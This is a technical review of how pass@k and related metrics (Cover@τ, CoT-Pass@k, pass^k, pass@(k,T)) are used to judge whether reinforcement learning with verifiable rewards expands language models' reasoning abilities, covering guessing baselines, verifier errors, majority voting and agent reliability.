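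In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind successes on the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. The base model solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems as too easy to guess. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, of which five had at least one valid solution and one was ambiguous. The trained model solved six, four of them with valid reasoning. The samples are small, but they suggest that lucky guesses do not explain most of the base model's successes.

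Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had a pass@k well above its base model's at every k tested, so the test can detect an expansion. However, DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and this comparison does not show where that larger model's abilities came from.

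### From crossing curves to "no new capability"

Yue and colleagues argue that base models solve more problems than RLVR-trained models at large k, that the base model can already solve nearly all the problems the trained model solves, and that it could have written the trained model's solutions. On this view, RLVR makes a model produce correct solutions more often but doesn't add new ones.

The crossing itself depends on the training method and its duration. In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark with six different algorithms. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a separate benchmark. A selection of the results:

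| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |

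RLOO and Reinforce++ matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts on both benchmarks. Reinforce++'s 0.6-point lead on Omni-MATH amounts to about five problems, which is weak evidence that training expanded what the model can solve, but the results show no sign of a loss either. With GRPO, the loss grew as training continued. The curves might still cross beyond k = 256.

The choice of temperature could also favour one model, since the best temperature at large k varies between models. Because training usually makes a model's outputs less varied, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as random as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher, so lower randomness explains at most part of the gap.

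Training can add solutions even when the total number of solved problems falls. It added none on AIME 2024, where the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. But in a published sample of LiveCodeBench coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed and failed four that the base model had solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting such losses separately, and distinguishes between preserving rare solutions, making common ones more reliable, and discovering new ones.

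To test whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

One study sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems from a base model and its RL-trained version. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses, meaning it gave them a relatively high average probability per token. But two problems are a very small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but makes the base model a million times less likely to write the solution.

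In the last step of their argument, Yue and colleagues treat a model as capable of solving a problem if it succeeds at least once in k attempts. They acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. Their conclusion is therefore about what a model can solve within a stated budget. For easy problems, the budget can be much smaller. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most probable token, and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts were correct. In that study, much of the benefit of short training runs came from better answer formatting.

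Researchers can also interpret a rise in coverage as evidence that training added nothing. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the high coverage as proof that the model already had the knowledge. But if a fall in pass@256 shows that training adds no capability, a rise can't simply show the same thing. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity performed about equally well at every stage of training.

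### When reliable steps add up

Pass@k can make an important gain look like only an improvement in reliability when a task requires many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model independently gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts (0.5^20), and even 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance of success. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task in 36% of attempts. The base model could already do every step, but an evaluation with a normal sampling budget would almost certainly have found no successful attempts.

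Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with four artificial algebra systems, including one based on a simplified Enigma cipher machine and another on Rubik's Cube. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families only on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that the original models had failed 128 times in a row, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. Success on a full problem correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on its steps.

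However, they count a problem as unsolvable after only 128 failed attempts. In their own example, a model with a 30% success rate on each of five steps completes the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would fail 128 attempts in a row about 73% of the time, but 1,024 attempts only about 8% of the time. The original model may therefore have been able to solve some of the problems that seemed solvable only after training, if given the larger budget that Yue and colleagues used. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

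Making each step more reliable lets a model complete longer chains of steps, but only up to a limit. A model has roughly an even chance of completing one step at 50% reliability per step, 13 in a row at 95%, and 69 at 99%. Longer chains still fail more often than not, and if the model can't do one of the necessary steps, greater reliability on the others doesn't help. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew how to plan. Weak planning still limited their performance on less familiar problems.

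How much this limit restricts a model depends on what the model can build from the steps it already knows. *Primitives and Paths* argues that a model may have all the skills needed to learn a task it has never completed. Training also happens in many rounds, so a solution that was rare for the base model can become common and lead to others that the base model would almost never have reached. A calculation that treats steps as independent cannot determine how far that process can go.

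### Training runs that reach new problems

Liu and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that reinforcement learning widens what a model can solve, using ProRL, a method for unusually long training. They reported that it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on problems where the model had done poorly, including logic puzzles. Wu, Xuan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the resulting models in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388.

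If training had changed nothing, chance would move roughly equal numbers of questions into and out of the solved set. The imbalance is therefore good evidence of an overall loss, though some of the 48 gains may be due to luck. Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL solved 96% of questions with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest budget tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

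Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for such losses. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated p is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can improve pass@1 but not pass@256, and it makes the model's outputs less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

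During the same training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts beforehand, although it stopped solving a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues show how to check whether such gains are due to luck. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt had not changed. If it succeeded only once in 256 attempts before training and 256 after, that success would come after training 50% of the time. If it succeeded five times, all five would come after training only 3% of the time. Five or more successes after training, with none before, are therefore much better evidence of a gain than one.

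When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This doesn't show that the model learned from problems it couldn't solve, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. The researchers then developed a method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. It changed pass@256 by at most 0.4 percentage points on three benchmarks and raised it by 10 points, or three problems out of 30, on AIME 2025. Standard GRPO had lowered pass@256 on MATH500 by 3.2 points. The new method was therefore better at preventing losses than at producing gains, though each result comes from a single training run.

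Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of expansion in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote new puzzles based on the computer game Manufactoria, in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model has to write its design in a programming notation that the researchers invented. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of 100 test puzzles from one family, with 128 attempts at each. If its average success rate had been as high as one in 4,000, 12,800 failures in a row would have been unlikely.

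Ordinary GRPO made no progress on this family because every attempt received a reward of zero. Sun and colleagues first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, then switched after about 100 steps to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly another 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved every test puzzle. Partial credit gave the model a training signal before it could produce a full solution, which the all-or-nothing rewards in Yue and colleagues' experiments could not do.

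Easier problems can have a similar effect. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that adding them to the training data helped a model learn a task it had never solved, with no change to the algorithm. The choice of easier problems matters, though. Sun and colleagues found that practice on colour-matching puzzles prepared the model for the target family, which also involves finding patterns, while practice on number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty did not.

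Neither method works everywhere. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the model never found a complete solution, even with partial credit. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine skills it had practised separately, and solved 60–70% of some combined problems it had almost never solved before. On problems that required a qualitatively different approach, its success rate stayed near zero.

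*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains in mathematics. Its method uses 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model rarely or never solves. A stronger model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these per round, and the weaker model learns from them before continuing with GRPO. Three rounds raised average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In total, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed to solve, but failed 38 that the originals had solved.

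The worked solutions make this partly distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand coverage, so the result does not show the effect of reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores also raise doubts about the size of the gain. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved only five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts before training. The much smaller distilled model from which ProRL started solved 28 of them in 8,192 attempts. The extra attempts may not explain such a large gap. If a short output limit or a strict answer format caused many of the larger model's failures, some of its improvement could come from learning to finish its answers in the required form.

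## Guessing, weak checkers and the problem of choosing an answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved after a single success, so with enough attempts, a lucky guess or a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can count as much as a sound solution. The dispute over reinforcement learning prompted several stricter measures. Even a sound solution is of little use to someone who can't tell it apart from the failed attempts.

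### Guessing from a short list

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) examined a set of probability problems from OMEGA, a benchmark of computer-generated mathematics questions. The test set has only 30 distinct correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their starting model for reinforcement learning, reached a pass@k of 1 within 8,192 attempts.

A program that picked evenly among those 30 values would do just as well. Its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

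1 − (29/30)^k

which is 3.3% at one attempt, 51% at 21 and 98.7% at 128. At 8,192 attempts, its chance of missing is less than one in 10^120. The model did not have the list of values, so its guesses would have been more scattered, but this makes little difference at such a large k. Guessing evenly among 1,000 values succeeds only 12% of the time with 128 attempts, but 99.97% of the time with 8,192.

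The same calculation gives a baseline for any benchmark with short answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts, or 19 out of 30. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. That total alone is weak evidence of reasoning, so it matters that they excluded easily guessed problems and read the solutions. Guessing is a much smaller concern for programs and formal proofs, because the number of possible outputs is enormous.

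### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ on each attempt. Here τ is a threshold between 0 and 1, not the sampling temperature. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds.

To prove this, take one task with success probability p. The function 1 − (1 − x)^k is 0 at x = 0 and has the derivative k(1 − x)^(k−1), so

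1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

with τ running from 0 to p. Multiplying the integrand by 1 where τ is at most p, and by 0 elsewhere, lets the integral run from 0 to 1 without changing its value. Averaging over tasks turns this factor into the share of tasks with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ. Therefore

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

with τ running from 0 to 1. The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) are the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution, so they integrate to 1.

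At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, and pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero. At k = 10, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.26, and at k = 1,024, on thresholds below 0.003. Pass@1,024 is therefore close to the share of tasks that the model solves at least a few times in a thousand attempts. Training that raised the success rate on a task from 5% to 95% would leave pass@1,024 almost unchanged.

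Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A solves every problem half the time, while Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts A reaches 99.9% and B stays at 50%. On Cover@τ, A scores 100% for thresholds up to 0.5 and zero above that, while B scores 50% at every threshold above zero, so each model leads by 50 points over half the range.

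They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods and tested it on problems that differed systematically from the training problems. KL-Cov and Unlikeliness are variants of GRPO that aim to keep a model's solutions varied, while PPO and GSPO are related general-purpose algorithms. These are the averages over five OMEGA tasks:

| Method | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
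|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% |
| PPO | 18.38% | 22.66% | 13.68% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% |
| Unlikeliness | 17.02% | 20.94% | 11.94% |

KL-Cov leads in every column. Its score is 3.4 times the starting model's at pass@1 and 21 times at a threshold of 0.8, although the gap in percentage points grows only from 20 to 22. GSPO moves from third to second at the higher threshold, but it began only 0.4 points behind PPO, so the change in order means little. The order changed more clearly on a calculus task from another benchmark, Reasoning Gym. GRPO led at pass@1, with 59.7% to KL-Cov's 58.6%, but KL-Cov led at a threshold of 0.8, with 56.3% to 48.7%.

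On the harder version of the probability problems, the starting model overtook all the trained ones at large k. It also did well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 0.01, but its score had dropped sharply by a threshold of 0.025. Guessing uniformly among 30 answers succeeds 3.3% of the time, so the model solved many of these problems less often than such guessing would.

A threshold removes guesses only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing, but a high threshold also removes rare but genuine solutions. A model that proves a theorem once in 200 attempts scores zero at τ = 0.2, although the proof is valuable to anyone with a program that can check it. Cover@τ also depends only on the final answer.

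### Requiring sound reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through invalid steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. On an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still got the correct answer, 480. On another problem, it counted the rectangles inside a 12-sided polygon by choosing pairs of lines whether or not they were parallel, then halved the total to get 315, which was also correct.

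Their metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt as a success only if the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are both correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c is the number of attempts that meet both conditions.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up with or overtook the trained one on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve performance on Minerva, which includes physics problems and answers in varied formats.

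Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. They ran it three times on each solution and report the results when one, two or all three verdicts had to be favourable. If the model accepted flawed reasoning 20% of the time and its errors were independent, requiring three favourable verdicts would cut that rate to 0.8%. Among 100 flawed solutions with correct answers, there would still be a 55% chance that at least one passed.

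The errors are unlikely to be independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Judges can also be far too lenient. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. In the hardest group of problems, the experts found 49% of the accepted solutions wrong, while two model judges found 24.4% and 12.6% wrong.

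A judge can also reject valid solutions. Wen and colleagues' instructions listed missing steps as a fault, which could lower the score of a base model that writes tersely. Their manual checks focused on cases of flawed reasoning, so they provide little evidence of how often the judge rejected sound solutions. The consistent lead on AIME suggests that the base model's pass@k included many correct answers reached through bad reasoning. However, the size of that lead depends on the judge, and the main comparison covers only one pair of models.

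### How a small error rate takes over

Let e be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong attempt. On a task that the model never solves, the measured pass@k is

1 − (1 − e)^k

With e = 1%, this is 1% at one attempt, 63% at 100 and 99.996% at 1,000. If a model always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the other half, its measured coverage would rise from 50.5% at one attempt to 82% at 100. An evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model can solve many of the harder tasks if given enough attempts.

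False positives also affect tasks that the model sometimes solves. If the verifier accepts every correct attempt, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

(1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

With e still at 1%, this share is 1% when p = 50%, about 50% when p = 1%, and 91% when p = 0.1%. A large k adds coverage mainly on tasks with low p, where an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to measure the problem. They treated the original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the truth. One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed the original tests, which used only integers, but failed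 the extended ones.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so even with unlimited attempts they could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests. Both results can be true, because a stronger model can write fewer wrong programs overall while the wrong ones it writes are more plausible.

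Stroebl and colleagues also found that successes became less reliable with more attempts. They explain this by dividing tasks into two kinds. In figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. After two rejections the task is almost certainly hard, so 58% of the programs accepted on the third attempt are wrong.

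Rao and colleagues' human checks show the same pattern in mathematics. Of the accepted solutions that took the model two attempts, 28% were wrong, compared with 35% of those that took three or four attempts and 49% of those that took five to eight.

If a false positive does harm, a user may be better off stopping early. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, 0 to no accepted program and a negative value to an accepted wrong one. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

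Evaluators can test whether false positives explain a high pass@k. For image generators, *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) measures e directly by checking images against prompts that they were not made for. It also recomputes pass@k with at least two successes required, estimated for each prompt as

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) − c × C(n−c, k−1) / C(n, k)

where the last term removes the groups of k attempts with exactly one success. The models' curves still crossed, at budgets that changed by no more than a factor of two, so isolated false positives did not cause the crossings. Requiring two successes is not a complete protection, however. At k = 256, it cuts the chance of wrongly counting an unsolved prompt from 23% to 3% if e = 0.1%, but only from 92% to 73% if e = 1%.

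A mistake in the formula's inputs can also inflate a score. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, warn against counting one submission's unit tests as separate attempts. A program that passes four of ten tests has failed, but entering n = 10 and c = 4 gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. Their demonstration uses mostly synthetic data, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is.

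### Choosing one answer

A user who wants a single answer needs to find a correct attempt as well as generate one. Suppose a verifier accepts or rejects each attempt, and the user picks at random among those it accepts. Let s be the probability that it accepts an attempt, and a the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted. Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

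(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and a/s is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. If p = 5% and the verifier accepts all correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones, then a = 0.05 and s = 0.069. With 100 attempts, coverage is 99.4%, but the user gets a correct answer only 72% of the time. More attempts can't raise that above 72.5%.

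Asking more judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a third of wrong answers are deceptive, and a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 90% of deceptive ones and no other wrong answers. A majority vote of three such judgements accepts 99.3% of correct answers and 97.2% of deceptive ones. The vote accepts 8% more wrong answers than a single judge but only 4.5% more correct ones, so the accepted answers become slightly less reliable. Iyengar found that the condition for such a loss held for real judges on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

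When there is no verifier, a common method is to choose the most frequent answer. This is usually called majority voting, even when no answer has more than half the votes. Iyengar reports that on MATH problems, the accuracy of majority voting over attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct levelled off near 43%, while coverage reached 98%.

As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the most probable answer eventually wins. The accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. For example, a correct answer with a 20% probability wins if the wrong answers are spread out so that each has a lower probability, but loses if one of them has a 30% probability.

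When a model's most probable answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more attempts lowers accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 25% of the time with 11 attempts and about 2% of the time with 101. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct, is 99.6% with 11 attempts.

Bay and Yearick tested their account on published records of repeated attempts. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage in 10,000 attempts, but voting levelled off at 87%. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 88% coverage in 256 attempts, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64. The model gave the correct answer in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, so on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer won without a majority.

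These results support the claim that voting accuracy has a ceiling, but not the title's suggestion that more sampling hurts. The 1-billion-parameter model was right about 27% of the time on a single attempt, and voting raised its accuracy by 18 points. Accuracy then levelled off without noticeably falling, because gains on some problems offset losses on others. A benchmark with a different mix of problems could show a decline, and Iyengar cites earlier work in which voting accuracy rose and then fell.

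The evidence also comes from small models released in 2024, and the measured ceiling applies to one set of sampling settings. Changing the temperature or prompt could change which answer is most frequent. Bay and Yearick predict that more varied answers would raise the ceiling, but leave that experiment to later work. Voting also doesn't work for most programs and essays, because two correct attempts rarely match word for word.

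### Succeeding every time

For an agent that handles refunds or insurance claims, a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's records, so choosing the best of several attempts is often not an option. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for such work. With c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

or the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Like pass@k, pass^k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, because p^k is the integral of kτ^(k−1) from 0 to p. These weights move towards τ = 1 as k grows, so pass^k at large k depends mainly on tasks that the model almost never fails.

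The two measures can differ greatly for the same model. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Software checked the final state of the company's databases for wrong, missing or extra changes. Qwen3.8-27B solved 51.7% of tasks on an average attempt (pass@1) and 89.4% at least once, but only 10.9% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times.

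If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Its actual pass^20 was higher because its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks and it was highly reliable on many others. The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large even at k = 3. For the coding agents in *SWE Atlas* (2026), the share of tasks solved in all three attempts was typically a third to a half of the share solved at least once.

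Pass^k is too low when a verifier rejects correct attempts, whereas pass@k is too high when it accepts wrong ones. If a verifier wrongly rejects 1% of correct attempts, a perfect agent's pass^20 falls to 82%. Both measures are also coarse when k equals n, as in Li and colleagues' results, because each task scores either 0 or 1. An agent that succeeds on 97% of attempts would score 0 on 46% of tasks with 20 attempts each, because it would fail at least once.

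The formula p^k assumes that attempts are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that agent runs often aren't. A booking that one run leaves in a shared database can block the next, and a server outage can make several runs fail together. Li and colleagues therefore reset the databases and opened a separate session for every attempt.

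## Attempts and turns measured together on search questions

An agent that fails a task may need another attempt, or it may need more turns within the same attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues introduced pass@(k,T) to distinguish these cases in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They concluded that reinforcement learning enables a search agent to answer questions the original model could not answer in any number of attempts, but their data support a weaker claim.

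### A question that needs two searches

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of an obscure film's director and knows nothing about the film or the director. Each search returns one paragraph, so the agent must first search for the film to get the director's name, then search for the director to get the nationality. If it gets the first step right 80% of the time and the second 70% of the time, it succeeds in 56% of attempts at T = 2, and at least once in two attempts 81% of the time.

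At T = 1, the agent learns the director's name and has to stop. Each new attempt starts without that name and stops at the same point. Unless the agent guesses the answer, pass@(k,1) is zero for every k, and all the failures are budget-censored.

Guessing matters more than the example suggests, because there are few plausible nationalities. If one guess in ten is right, 64 one-search attempts will include a correct answer 99.9% of the time. The agent might also guess the director's name and use its only search to look up the director. The argument is strongest for answers that are hard to guess, such as a date of birth.

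### Definitions

Evaluators estimate pass@(k,T) by applying the usual pass@k formula separately to the attempts made at each turn limit T. Zhai and colleagues define the capability boundary at T as the set of tasks for which pass@(k,T) is above zero as k tends to infinity. Training produces *capability expansion* if the trained agent's boundary contains at least one task that the original agent's does not, even if it loses others. Training produces an *efficiency improvement* on a task inside both boundaries if it raises pass@(1,T) for that task. *Interaction saturation* is the smallest T at which one more turn adds less than a chosen amount to pass@(k,T), at the largest k tested.

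Under these definitions, if training only makes an agent more efficient, its lead should be largest at small k and shrink as k grows. A lead that widens with k points to expansion.

A low score at a small turn limit T may only mean that the tasks need more turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) fixes k at 8 and varies T, so it also estimates the share of tasks that any agent could finish within each limit. For grid-crossing puzzles, this share can be calculated from the lengths of the shortest paths.

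### The experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training, on 100 problems in each of three categories. Mathematics problems from MATH-500, with no search tool, served as a control. The other two categories came from *HotpotQA* (2018), a set of questions meant to require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Comparison questions name the two things they ask about, such as two writers when the question is which was born first, so the agent can plan both searches at the start. For bridge questions, like the one about the director, the agent needs a name from the first search to write the second.

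Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, two relevant and eight distractors, and the search tool returned the paragraph whose words best matched the query. An attempt succeeded only if its answer matched the reference exactly, apart from differences in capitalization, articles and final punctuation.

The researchers trained two versions of the model on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, half of each kind. One learned to imitate 200 solutions that they had assembled from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs were relevant. The other practised with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with up to five searches per attempt and a reward only for an exact answer. They then drew 64 attempts per test question at each T of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, with fresh attempts for every limit. The table gives the number of bridge questions, out of 100, that each agent solved at least once:

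| Searches allowed (T) | Original | Imitation-trained | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 71 |
| 2 | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| 3 | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

At T = 5, the original agent scored 36.3% on a single attempt and the reinforcement-trained agent scored 33.5%. The trained agent caught up at about four attempts and led by 4 points at 64. Zhai and colleagues interpreted this as an expansion of capability, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Both agents levelled off at two searches, so reinforcement learning did not teach the model to chain more searches together.

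### Two-step questions with one-step answers

The original agent solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions with a single search, which should be nearly impossible if they need two. The likely reason is that many bridge questions don't need two steps. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) classified 100 bridge questions in the same ten-paragraph format and judged that only 27 did.

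In 35 of the others, the distractors were too weak. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find "pygmy chimpanzee" without learning what the reserve is for. Another 26 questions had more clues than a reader needed, and eight had only one step. The figure of 27 may not apply exactly to the agents, which had to find the right paragraph with a query instead of seeing all ten. Still, allowing a second search added only nine questions to the original agent's 67, while raising the number of one-search attempts from 16 to 64 had added six.

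The same problem affects tasks in which an agent types commands into a terminal. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, define a task's depth as the smallest number of turns that is enough to solve it no matter what the agent finds in the environment. They estimate depth by telling agents their turn limit and recording the smallest limit at which an agent succeeds. Of 296 solved tasks from four automatically generated datasets, 94% needed no more than three turns. On 88 tasks from one dataset, the median depth was one turn, but a Gemini model without a tight limit took a median of eight.

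The number of turns an agent takes is therefore a poorer measure of how much interaction a task requires than depth is. Among 105 solved tasks from two human-curated benchmarks, other models had lower pass rates on deeper tasks even after Huang and colleagues controlled for the length of the reference solution (a rank correlation of −0.31). When they controlled for depth, the number of turns taken had no clear relation to pass rates.

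### Five questions gained and one lost

The reinforcement-trained agent's four-point lead on bridge questions comes from five questions that only it solved and one that only the original agent solved. If training had made no difference, each of those six questions would have been equally likely to be solved by either agent, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur 22% of the time. The paper does not report this figure, which comes from an exact two-sided sign test on the published counts.

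The maths control shows how easily such shifts arise, since neither trained agent had practised mathematics. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved three problems that the original had missed and missed three that the original had solved. The imitation-trained agent gained five and lost none.

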